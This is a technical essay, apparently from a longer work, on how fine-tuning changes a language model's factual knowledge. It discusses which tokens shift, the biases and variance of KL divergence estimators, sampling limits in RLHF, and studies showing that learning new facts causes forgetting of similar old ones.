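The best evidence that fine-tuning mostly preserves facts is which words it changes. Lin and colleagues found that the most frequently shifted tokens were words such as "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". Others were used to open a reply politely ("Thank", "Hello"), introduce a list, refuse a request or start a closing reminder. They call these stylistic tokens. The words that carried the information mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In one reply, these included the breed name "Chihuahua" and details of the dog's weight and length.

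They concluded that the chat models relied mostly on knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly taught them how an assistant writes. Given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could produce the answer by itself. The KL between the models also fell as the reply went on. By the end, the base model often gave a probability close to 1 to the token the chat model had chosen.

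*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) used this pattern to improve base models without training them. A large base model wrote the answer, and a much smaller chat model supplied words wherever the large model was uncertain. This affected about 10% of the output. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the base model Llama-2-70b scored 26.6% alone and the small chat model scored 40.9%. Together they scored 57.4%, the same as the large chat model. With two other model families, the combination scored about eight points below the large chat model. The Llama result suggests that the base model already had the knowledge needed for that score, but not that the large chat model had kept everything the base model knew.

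In mathematics, too, numerals mostly changed little. Meng and colleagues compared the tokens that appeared most often at positions with a JS divergence below 0.01 with those that appeared most often at positions above 0.1. Numerals, operators and the structural parts of equations dominated the low group. The high group contained common function words, words used in reasoning and some fragments of equations. The same word could appear in both groups because its divergence depended on its role at that point in the solution. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens in the high group, yet nearly all of its occurrences had low divergence.

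The changed words in the models that Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO included non-stylistic ones such as "count", "sum", "total", "operation" and "determined", which the researchers link to calculation and decision-making. After SFT, the list included more words from the descriptions of the training problems, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". Neither list is evidence that training was replacing names or dates.

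In ordinary replies, a developer has good reason to expect most factual tokens to remain the model's first choice. The average KL can therefore also overstate how much a model's knowledge has changed. If a model averages 0.1 nats per token because it now opens politely and writes lists, its factual knowledge may have barely changed.

### Changes these methods can miss

A list of the words that change most often can leave out rare factual tokens, even when many of them change. If fine-tuning changed a different name in each of 1,000 replies, each name would count only once, while "However" could count hundreds of times and top the list. Meng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used word clouds, which have the same limitation because they show frequent tokens larger. Comparing factual tokens with the rest requires labelling the names, dates and recalled numbers in each reply and measuring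 their divergence as a group.

Numerals in a calculation are also a weak proxy for recalled numbers. After "12 × 4 =", the model can work out the next token from the prefix, but it usually has to retrieve the founding year of a football club from its weights. RLVR on mathematics also rewards correct arithmetic, which should help preserve those numerals but not a founding year that no training problem mentions. The science questions in GPQA-Diamond probably require more recalled facts than the AIME problems do, but a count over all tokens can't show whether those facts changed.

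The share of tokens that shift can also depend on whether the prompts are about the training topic. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to make fewer factual errors, using pairs of short biographies of famous people and teaching the models to prefer the more accurate one in each pair. For the token comparison, they used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. They counted a token as shifted if its rank had changed at all. Shifted tokens were less than a third as common on open-ended questions about other topics as on biographies.

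Yuan and colleagues concluded that training had too little effect outside biographies to make the models more accurate there. After several kinds of preference training, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct even did worse on short factual questions and on questions with a false premise. The largest reported fall on unfamiliar topics was 8.47%. But the token counts and these scores come from different models and question sets, so they don't show whether a small number of shifted tokens caused the loss of accuracy.

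Rank counts can also miss large changes, because a token can lose much of its probability and still rank first. Suppose the right date falls from 0.90 to 0.50 while the other tokens keep their relative proportions. If the strongest wrong year started at 0.02, it rises only to 0.10. The position counts as unshifted and greedy decoding still gives the right date, but sampling from the model now gets it wrong half the time. The JS divergence is about 0.10, the threshold that Meng and colleagues used for high divergence. In their data, the top token stayed the same at about 30% of the high-divergence positions, so large changes without a change of rank are fairly common. In some of those cases, the model may have become more confident in its first choice.

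An outright error can also fall outside the "shifted" category. If the base model ranks 1911 first and 1903 second for the year of Marie Curie's chemistry prize, and the fine-tuned model wrongly answers 1903, the position counts as marginal. A plausible wrong answer is often the base model's second choice, so the 5% to 7% of positions labeled shifted leave out one of the most likely kinds of factual error. To find such errors, developers also need to check the marginal positions, which made up another 14.5% in the comparison between the base and chat models.

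Truncating the distributions hides other changes. When Meng and colleagues calculated divergence, they usually kept only the most likely tokens, enough for their probabilities to total at least 0.7, and rescaled these to sum to one, because their program sampled from the same truncated distribution. If the probability of the right date falls from 0.90 to 0.75, that date is the only token left in either model's truncated distribution, so the measured divergence is zero. On the full distributions, the JS divergence is 0.02 nats, and the model's chance of error rises from 10% to 25%. A right answer with a probability of 0.02 can disappear without changing the measured divergence if the same wrong answer has a probability of at least 0.7 in both models.

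The researchers repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions and found the same sparsity, so truncation is unlikely to have produced the overall pattern. Unlikely answers could still have changed without showing up in this check, because even the complete loss of such an answer adds very little to the full divergence. The rank method doesn't use truncation, but it covers only the token that the fine-tuned model chose, so it misses a right answer that falls from second place to tenth while the same wrong answer stays on top.

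### Uncertain predictions

Tokens change more often where the base model was uncertain. Fei and colleagues measured this on 200 questions from each of three sets, covering school mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended instructions. On the mathematics questions, Llama-2-70b and its chat version had different top tokens more than 90% of the time when the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.1. Their top tokens usually matched when the base model was very certain.

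The 11% of positions that fell below a cutoff of 0.5 contained over 80% of the positions where the chat model's choice ranked below third in the base model. A position below the cutoff was therefore more than 30 times as likely to show such a shift as one above it.

Meng and colleagues found a related pattern using entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Under SimpleRL and SFT, high divergence occurred mostly where the base model had high entropy. DAPO also changed many predictions that the base model had made with confidence. Tokens with high probability in the reference model are therefore less likely to change, but they still can.

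The measurements cover all tokens together and don't separate long-tail facts from other uncertain predictions. Long-tail facts may be especially likely to change, since the right answer often has a low probability before fine-tuning, but this is an inference.

The uncertainty in these studies may be mostly about wording. A base model has many reasonable ways to begin a reply, and fine-tuning pushes it towards the same few openings thousands of times. Fine-tuning doesn't similarly push it towards a particular founding year, so the divergence at those tokens could stay small even though the base model was unsure of the year.

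When two years are almost equally probable, even a tiny divergence can change the greedy answer. This may also explain part of the disagreement that Fei and colleagues measured, since a first choice with a probability below 0.1 often has other tokens with similar probabilities. If so, greedy answers to many questions about long-tail facts could change with very little effect on the KL at those tokens. Some of those changes would correct a wrong answer.

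## What KL measured on sampled text leaves out

During training, developers usually estimate KL from responses that the model has just written. Lambert gives code for the core of the procedure, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Have the current model write one or more responses to each prompt.
3. Run both models over each response and record the log-probability that each gives to every token in it.
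4. Subtract the reference model's log-probabilities from the current model's, add up the differences within each response, and average over the batch.

The result estimates the reverse KL over the training prompts. A changed fact can affect this estimate only if some prompt calls for the fact and the response reaches the point where the fact belongs. The estimate then depends on which token the model samples there.

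### Prompts that never come up

Suppose users ask about the village football club once in every 100,000 prompts, and a training run draws 50,000 prompts at random. The probability that none of them asks about the club is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$$

In 61% of such runs, the changed founding year adds nothing to the measured KL. In another 30%, the question appears once, and the 1.99 nats at the date raise the run's average by 0.00004 nats per response. A run would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including the question.

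Extra responses to the same prompts don't improve these odds. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025), which compares ways to apply the KL penalty, used five responses per prompt. At that rate, 50,000 responses cover only 10,000 prompts, and the chance of missing the club rises to 90%. If every training prompt is a mathematics problem, the chance is 100% however long the run lasts.

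Sampling detects changes to rarely asked facts much better as a group than individually. If 10,000 facts each have a frequency of one in 100,000, questions about them make up 10% of all prompts. A run of 50,000 prompts would miss about 6,100 of these facts but still include about 5,000 questions about the others. If all 10,000 facts had changed as the founding year did, the average would rise by about 0.2 nats per response. Widespread damage can therefore raise the average noticeably if the training prompts include enough such questions. The average still doesn't show which of the 6,100 missed facts changed.

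### Dates the model no longer gives

Even when a prompt asks about the club, the fine-tuned model may not give the date. For instance, training that rewards caution could lead it to describe the club's history without mentioning a year.

Suppose the reference model includes the founding year in 90% of its replies about the club, and the fine-tuned model in only 1%. If the two models differ only in whether they include it, the reverse KL for that choice is 0.01 × log(0.01/0.90) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.10), or 2.22 nats, which is a clear sign of the omission. But because the fine-tuned model gives a year in only 1% of replies, a fall in the right year's probability from 0.90 to 0.05 adds just 0.02 nats. The total is 2.24 nats if the model has lost the year and 2.22 if it would still give the right one when a user asked for it directly, so a developer could hardly use the KL to tell these cases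 apart.

A KL penalty can even encourage the omission. The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the model's weights, and Tang and Munos show that the full gradient of the sequence KL includes each token's effect on later divergence. The words that introduce the founding year therefore carry part of the penalty for the year itself. If the right date stays at 0.05 and the reward doesn't depend on whether the reply includes it, giving the year in 90% of replies costs 0.90 × 1.99, or 1.79 nats. The share that minimises the sequence KL is lower:

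$$\frac{0.90\,e^{-1.99}}{0.90\,e^{-1.99} + 0.10} \approx 0.55$$

At 55%, the KL falls to 1.50 nats. Restoring the right date would bring it to zero, so the penalty also encourages that, but leaving the date out more often achieves part of the reduction. Many training programs use a penalty that omits the effect on later tokens. This removes the incentive to avoid the date, but training then doesn't optimise the sequence KL as intended.

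### Estimates from a single token

Where a response does reach the date, the basic procedure uses only the token that the model chose. Let $r = q(y)/p(y)$ be the ratio between the probabilities that the reference model and the fine-tuned model give to that token. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a widely cited technical note, calls the plain log-ratio k1:

$$k_1 = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = -\log r$$

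k1 is an unbiased estimator of the reverse KL, so its average over many draws from the fine-tuned model approaches the true value. A single value is negative when the model draws a token that has become less likely. In the football club example, k1 is log(0.05/0.90), or −2.89 nats, when the model chooses the right date, and 2.25 nats when it chooses any other token. A reply that still gives the right date therefore lowers the measured KL.

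Schulman's non-negative alternative is

$$k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

The average of $r$ is the sum of $p(v) \times q(v)/p(v)$ over all tokens, which is 1, so adding $r - 1$ doesn't change the average. Since $\log r$ never exceeds $r - 1$, k3 can't be negative. Schulman compared the estimators on two normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. When the true KL was 0.5 nats, it was 2 times the KL for k1 and 1.7 times for k3. The bias of a third estimator, k2, which is half the squared log-ratio, grew from 0.2% in the first test to 25% in the second. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), k3 is now the most common choice because it is unbiased and never negative.

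A third method uses the whole vocabulary instead of one token. For $M$ sampled responses to a prompt, it computes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T_m}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t})\big)$$

where $y^{(m)}_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$ in response $m$, and $T_m$ is that response's length. Amini and colleagues call this the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, after a theorem that averaging out part of an estimate's randomness can't increase its variance. Here the average runs over all possible next tokens, with the prefix held fixed, so the KL at each visited prefix is exact.

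*Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) gives the variance that this removes from k1 at a fixed prefix:

$$\mathrm{Var}(k_1) = \sum_v p(v)\left(\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right)^2$$

The table applies the three methods to the founding year, whose probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.05. All values are in nats.

| Method | Model chooses the right date | Model chooses another token | Average | Standard deviation |
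|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −2.89 | 2.25 | 1.99 | 1.12 |
| k3 | 14.11 | 1.36 | 1.99 | 2.78 |
| Exact KL at the prefix | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0 |

Here k3 is noisier than k1, the reverse of Schulman's result. When fine-tuning makes the model lose a fact, the correct token is likely under the reference model but very unlikely under the fine-tuned one. On the rare occasions when the fine-tuned model samples that token, the ratio $r$ becomes very large.

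The problem gets worse as the right date becomes less likely. If its probability falls to 0.0001, the true KL is 2.30 nats, and k3 is about 8,990 for the right date and 1.40 for any other token. Among 1,000 replies that reach the date, there is a 90% chance that none gives the right one. In that case k3 averages 1.40 nats, almost 40% too low, even though it is an unbiased estimator.

### Bias and variance in a real model

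Amini and colleagues proved that the Rao-Blackwellised estimator is unbiased and that its variance never exceeds that of k1, provided both variances are finite. The estimate also can't be negative, because it sums exact KL divergences.

They tested the methods on GPT-2, a small language model, which had already been trained to write film reviews. They used DPO to make its reviews more positive and compared the result with the version before DPO. They used 512 openings of real reviews as prompts, sampled 4,000 continuations for each, and calculated how much each estimate would vary with one or ten continuations per prompt.

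| Method | Average KL (nats) | Standard deviation, 1 continuation | Standard deviation, 10 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| k3, applied to whole responses | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The very large k3 values came from negative reviews that the original model would readily have written but the fine-tuned model almost never wrote. For some prompts, k3's variance can be unbounded. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability, though a sample that misses a few huge values would also average too low, as in the date example. Their test exaggerates the problem for programs that apply k3 token by token, as GRPO does, because the ratio for a whole response multiplies the ratios of all its tokens and can become far more extreme.

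The Rao-Blackwellised estimator had about half the variance of k1. All the remaining variation comes from which prefixes the sampled responses contain. Calculating the KL exactly at the founding year removes the sampling noise at that position, but it adds nothing when a reply omits the year or a prompt is never sampled. The exact calculation also keeps the weights of the reverse KL, so losing an answer that the reference model already gave a low probability adds very little.

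### The cost of exact KL

Developers often avoid the exact calculation because it takes a lot of computation. Much of the recent work on this comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher on text that the student generates. The penalty has the same formula, with the teacher as the reference model. *KL for a KL* (2026) points out that exact training for Alibaba's Qwen3 models has to process a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens at every position. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) calls the single-token estimate the most common choice in distillation.

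That paper also describes a compromise that keeps only the student's $k$ most likely tokens and rescales both models' probabilities to sum to one. Like the truncation that Meng and colleagues used, this can hide a lost fact completely. If the right date has fallen to 0.0001 and dropped out of the top $k$, but the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the measured KL is zero instead of 2.30 nats.

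*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a safer version that adds up the terms for the top $k$ tokens without rescaling, then draws one token from the rest and weights it so that the total is unbiased. In the example, if the top tokens held nearly all the remaining probability, they alone would give almost the full 2.30 nats, because the sum includes how much more likely they have become.

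The full calculation is also becoming more practical. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that processes the vocabulary in blocks and keeps running totals, so it doesn't have to store every probability for a long response. For measurement alone, Amini and colleagues show that the full calculation has the same order of running time as k1, because a model already computes scores for the whole vocabulary each time it generates a token.

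### Noise in the average

Even if KL were computed exactly at every prefix, it would vary enough between responses to hide one changed date. With 1,000 responses and an assumed standard deviation of 5 nats per response, the standard error of the mean is 5/√1,000, or about 0.16 nats. If one prompt in 1,000 asks about the club, the changed date adds 0.002 nats to the mean, and the standard error is about 80 times that.

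The experiment by Amini and colleagues suggests that 5 nats is a reasonable assumption. If their figure of 0.16 is the standard deviation of an average over 512 prompts with one continuation each, the standard deviation for a single response is about 0.16 × √512, or 3.6 nats. Differences between prompts would add to this.

Even if the Rao-Blackwellised method reduced the noise by the same proportion as in their test, the standard error would only fall to 0.11 nats, more than 50 times the effect. There is also a 37% chance that none of the original 1,000 prompts asks about the club. But one response that reaches the date is enough to reveal the change if the developer computes the exact KL at that position and looks at it on its own.

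### From an estimate to a penalty

A training log could show an accurate KL estimate while the KL penalty did nothing, on average, to hold the model near the reference. Training programs compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which normally ignores how the weights affect which responses the model samples. Tang and Munos show that differentiating k1 in this way gives a gradient that averages zero.

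Shah and colleagues compared the KL estimators k1 and k3 both as a penalty subtracted from the reward and as a term added to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct for the reverse sequence KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
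| k3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Forward KL at each visited prefix | Stable |

When a program estimates the forward KL in the last row from single tokens, almost all of the training signal towards the right answer comes from responses that still contain it. This limits how much it helps with lost facts, even though forward KL gives more weight to what the reference model considered likely. If the right date has a probability of 0.0001, the update raises that date's score very strongly in one draw out of 10,000 on average. In the other draws it mostly moves probability among the wrong tokens. A run that reached the place for the date 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of never drawing the right one. An exact forward KL would apply the full training signal each time the model reached that place.

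Shah and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on mathematics and got better results with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. On college physics, chemistry and biology questions, the average relative advantage was about 19% for Qwen and 4% for Llama. These questions require reasoning as well as recall, so the results don't show which method better preserves individual facts.

Zhang and Ba recommend a token-by-token penalty for long reasoning, because a sequence penalty penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it. Shah and colleagues' token-by-token versions had biased gradients, but that doesn't directly contradict this recommendation. Zhang and Ba also replace the frozen reference model with a moving average of the model's recent weights, so here too, small steps can add up to a large change while the measured KL stays low.

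### Measuring on fixed text

Developers can also run both models over a fixed set of passages or stored replies. If a passage contains the words "The club was founded in", both models predict the year, even if the fine-tuned model would no longer write that sentence. In the example of the omitted date, stored replies from the reference model reach the year 90% of the time, so the change in the prediction of the year adds 0.90 × 1.99, or 1.79 nats, to the average exact reverse KL, instead of 0.02. Fixed text also makes successive versions of a model easier to compare.

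On fixed text, a developer can still compute either direction of KL exactly at each prefix. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) explains that the choice of text determines only the prefixes where KL is measured.

k1 and k3 don't give valid KL estimates on the passage's own tokens, because the fine-tuned model didn't sample them. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which calculates k3, the result on such tokens estimates neither direction of KL. If the passage gives the right founding year, k1 is −2.89 nats and k3 is 14.11, while the true reverse and forward KLs are 1.99 and 2.38. A developer who averaged k1 over these passages would see the estimated divergence fall when the model lost a fact. The log-probabilities are still useful on their own, since a drop of 2.89 nats shows how much less likely the right year has become.

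An average over fixed prefixes also differs from the sequence KL in the RLHF penalty, which depends on how often the fine-tuned model would write each prefix. A developer can correct for this by weighting each stored response by its probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) cautions that such weights often have high variance. The correction would also undo the benefit for the omitted date, because it would give little weight to replies the fine-tuned model rarely writes.

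Fixed text can still leave out a rare fact. If a developer draws 50,000 passages at random from a source where one in 100,000 mentions the club's founding year, there is a 61% chance that none of them mentions it. Fixed text can also miss new errors. If the fine-tuned model starts naming the club's first captain and gets the name wrong, stored replies that never mention a captain won't reveal the error. To check particular facts, a developer has to choose passages or questions that cover them.

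## How training changes facts that are not in its data

Fine-tuning can make a model give the wrong founding year for the football club even if no training example mentions the club. Most of the tokens that change in ordinary replies are stylistic, but facts can change too because the model uses the same weights to answer many questions. An update that corrects an answer about one subject therefore also changes the scores for answers about others. The size of the change depends largely on how similarly the model represents the subjects.

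### How an update spreads

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose its output for input $x_1$ is too low by $r$. The smallest change to the weights that corrects this also changes the output for another input $x_h$ by

$$r\,\frac{x_1 \cdot x_h}{x_1 \cdot x_1}$$

If both inputs are vectors of length 1, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.7, the output for the other input changes by 70% of the correction, and at a cosine of zero it stays the same.

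A small update to a language model behaves much like an update to a linear model, with gradients in place of inputs. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves a lower bound on how much fine-tuning changes a model's outputs on inputs outside the training data. The bound grows with the size of the corrections and with the overlap between the gradients for the training examples and those for the other inputs. If the overlap is large, keeping the weights close to their old values doesn't prevent these side effects.

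Their theorem assumes a squared-error loss and only a few training examples, and the bound weakens as examples are added. They tested it on linear and simple non-linear models. The theorem is about the average change over a set of inputs, so it can't be used to predict which facts will change.

### Findings from 2024

Researchers had long suspected that training a model on facts it doesn't know would teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions built from the database Wikidata. They first asked the pretrained model each question with ten different prompts, each containing a different set of four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the greedy answer and 16 sampled answers, then sorted the questions into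 four categories.

| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, sampled answers sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

Next they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown questions, and tested it on questions outside the training set. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. When they stopped training at peak accuracy on a development set, after five to ten passes over the data, the Unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorised every example, and sets with more Unknown examples led to lower accuracy. When they trained without the Unknown examples, 50 passes did very little harm, so the damage came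 from learning the Unknown facts and not from long training alone.

A simple regression fitted the results well, with an R² of 0.86:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

$K$ is the share of the training set made up of Known examples that the model has learned, and $U$ is the same share for Unknown examples. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4.2 points. For seven types of fact that were not in the training data, it lowers the predicted accuracy by 1.5 points.

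*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) found that obscure facts can make worse training data than famous ones, even when the model has seen both in pretraining. In one experiment, the answer to every training question was USA, soccer or actor. One training set asked about popular subjects (e.g. which country Chrysler is from) and the other about obscure ones. On test questions with different answers, accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. Without fine-tuning it was 20.1%, so even the obscure set improved accuracy.

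Ghosal and colleagues attribute the gap to how a model reaches an answer. It can use what it has stored about the subject, or it can rely on the form of the question alone, for example by answering "actor" to any question about an occupation. Training on weakly stored facts strengthens the second method and reduces the model's attention to the subject's name. This affects answers about every subject in questions of the same form.

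### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment of Gekhman and colleagues with other models to find out why learning new facts damages old ones. They sorted questions into the same four categories, using 20 prompts per question, each with three random examples, and kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts for the main experiment. The questions covered four relations: a location's country, a country's capital, a creative work's language and a creative work's country of origin.

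The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and held-out accuracy reached 93%. As it learned the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers trained only on the 8,000 HighlyKnown facts, held-out accuracy stayed near 96%. This confirms that the drop came from learning new facts, not from the question format or from training for too long.

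Two larger models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, ended at 85% to 86% with new facts in the training set and at 95% to 97% without them.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained parts of the 1.5-billion-parameter model while freezing the rest. The more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it generally lost.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1% | 93% |
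| One part of the feed-forward layers ("down") | 9% | 92% |
| Another part of the feed-forward layers ("gate" and "up") | 24% | 88% |
| All of the feed-forward layers | 94% | 78% |
| All weights | 95% | 78% |

The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on 229 held-out factual questions rose from 82.1% to 86.9% and then fell to 79.5%. The final accuracy was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the starting model.

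### Name-like subjects and random identifiers

Learning new facts could damage old ones in several ways. The model could run out of storage capacity, or it could pick up a general habit of answering when it doesn't know. Each new fact could also disrupt only old facts about similar subjects. Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations with invented locations, each paired with a real country.

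One set of locations had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other set had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording, countries and training procedure were the same for both. In every run, the model learned all the new facts and still got at least 90% of the known training facts right.

Training on a million new facts lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points when the subjects were name-like strings and by about 4 points when they were random identifiers. With identifiers, the drop stayed between 0 and 4 points from 1,000 to a million new facts. If the model had run out of capacity or learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, the identifiers should have caused a large drop too.

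The type of answer made little difference to the loss. The researchers replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels and again trained on a million facts. Across answer types, the loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like subjects and 4 points for identifiers.

Real names and random identifiers differ in many ways, so Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine between the model's internal vectors for each set and its vectors for real cities. They then trained on 10,000 facts from each set.

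| Subjects of the new facts | Average cosine with real cities, last layer | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like strings | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rose from each level of similarity to the next, which is good evidence that the degree of similarity matters. The researchers measured similarity before training, so the damage can't have caused the similarity. But the test covered only four levels, one type of question and a small model, and names that resemble real places more closely may also differ in other ways.

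The model's internal vectors for held-out subjects also moved further when the new subjects had name-like strings. In a middle layer, the vectors shifted by about 5% in cosine distance during the first pass of training, whatever the new subjects were. After that, the shift stayed at about 5% with identifiers but grew to about 11% with name-like strings.

### A simple memory model

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of memory in which each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$ and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. A matrix $W$ stores the facts, and the score of an answer comes from multiplying the three together:

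$$W = \sum_x u_{a(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Here $a(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$. If all the subject vectors had length 1 and were perpendicular to one another, multiplying $W$ by $k_x$ would return exactly the vector for $a(x)$. When subject vectors overlap, the product also includes a little of each similar subject's answer.

Now train on a new fact with subject $j$ and answer $a_j$. The usual loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer. Its derivative with respect to the score of answer $y$ is $p_j(y)$, the probability that the model currently gives to $y$, minus 1 if $y$ is the right answer. The score depends on $W$ through the product $u_y k_j^\top$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ adds

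$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_j^\top, \qquad \bar{u}_j = \sum_y p_j(y)\,u_y$$

For a held-out subject $h$, the score of answer $y$ changes by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\; u_y^\top (u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j) \times k_j^\top k_h$$

The first part depends only on the answers. The second part is the overlap between the two subjects, and it determines which old facts training affects.

Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. Before the update, it gives Greece a probability of 0.1 and Italy 0.2. Assume also that the country vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is $\rho$, the score of Greece for Milan rises by $0.9\eta\rho$ and the score of Italy falls by $0.2\eta\rho$. Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by $1.1\eta\rho$, although neither Milan nor Italy appears in the training example.

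Pushes from different new facts partly cancel, so after $N$ facts their typical size grows with the square root of the summed squared overlaps. The model forgets the old fact when the pushes exceed its margin, $m_h$. With a normal approximation, this gives

$$\Pr(\text{forget } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{N}(k_j^\top k_h)^2$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the vectors and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting therefore rises with overlap, with the number of new facts and with the learning rate, and falls with the margin. A hundred times as many new facts with the same overlap make the typical push ten times as large. Doubling the margin offsets a fourfold increase in the number of facts.

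The derivation holds the subject vectors fixed, although the researchers' measurements show that these vectors move during training. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but the same countries recur as answers in their experiments. They present the result as predicting only that more overlap should mean more forgetting, not how much more.

If the measured cosines are used as the overlaps, the formula can even wrongly rank sets of new facts by how much forgetting they cause. No squared cosine can exceed 1, so $S_h$ is at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like subjects. For a million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45, $S_h$ averages at least 202,500. The formula would therefore predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3. One possible reason is that the cosines include a component common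 to nearly all subjects. The new facts were spread evenly over the countries, so pushes through that component would largely cancel.

### Margin and the size of the divergence

When two answers are nearly tied, the greedy answer can change with very little KL. In the memory model, training on other facts could cause such a change. Suppose two questions each have two plausible dates, and training on other facts reduces the right date's score margin over the wrong date by 0.5 in both. In the first question, the right date starts with a probability of 0.90, which is a margin of log 9, or 2.2. Its probability falls to 0.85, the greedy answer stays right, and the reverse KL at the date is 0.015 nats. In the second question, the right date starts at 0.55, a margin of 0.2. Its probability falls to 0.43, the greedy answer becomes wrong, and the reverse KL is 0.031 nats.

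Interference can therefore change many greedy answers that have small margins, while the KL stays low even at the dates themselves. Penalizing the KL during training can still reduce interference, as it did in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues.

### The wording of the question

Damage can also spread by routes other than similar subjects. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them through further pretraining. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about some of these 2,000, but for one attribute, such as the university, they asked only about people the model had never seen.

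Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model had learned about before fine-tuning but who weren't in the fine-tuning questions. It fell less on the other attributes and on real-world questions. As the share of unfamiliar facts rose, the model put less attention on the person's name when producing the answer, which fits Ghosal and colleagues' explanation. Keeping some familiar people in the questions about the attribute reduced the drop in accuracy.

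Dang and colleagues then rewrote a set of reasoning questions to separate wording from meaning, and found that shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Training on the original questions with unfamiliar people reduced performance on the same questions about familiar people by 25.6%. On questions with similar wording, performance fell by 18.8% if the meaning was the same and by 16.6% if it was different. On questions with different wording, it fell by 6.7% if the meaning was the same and by 5.9% if it was different.

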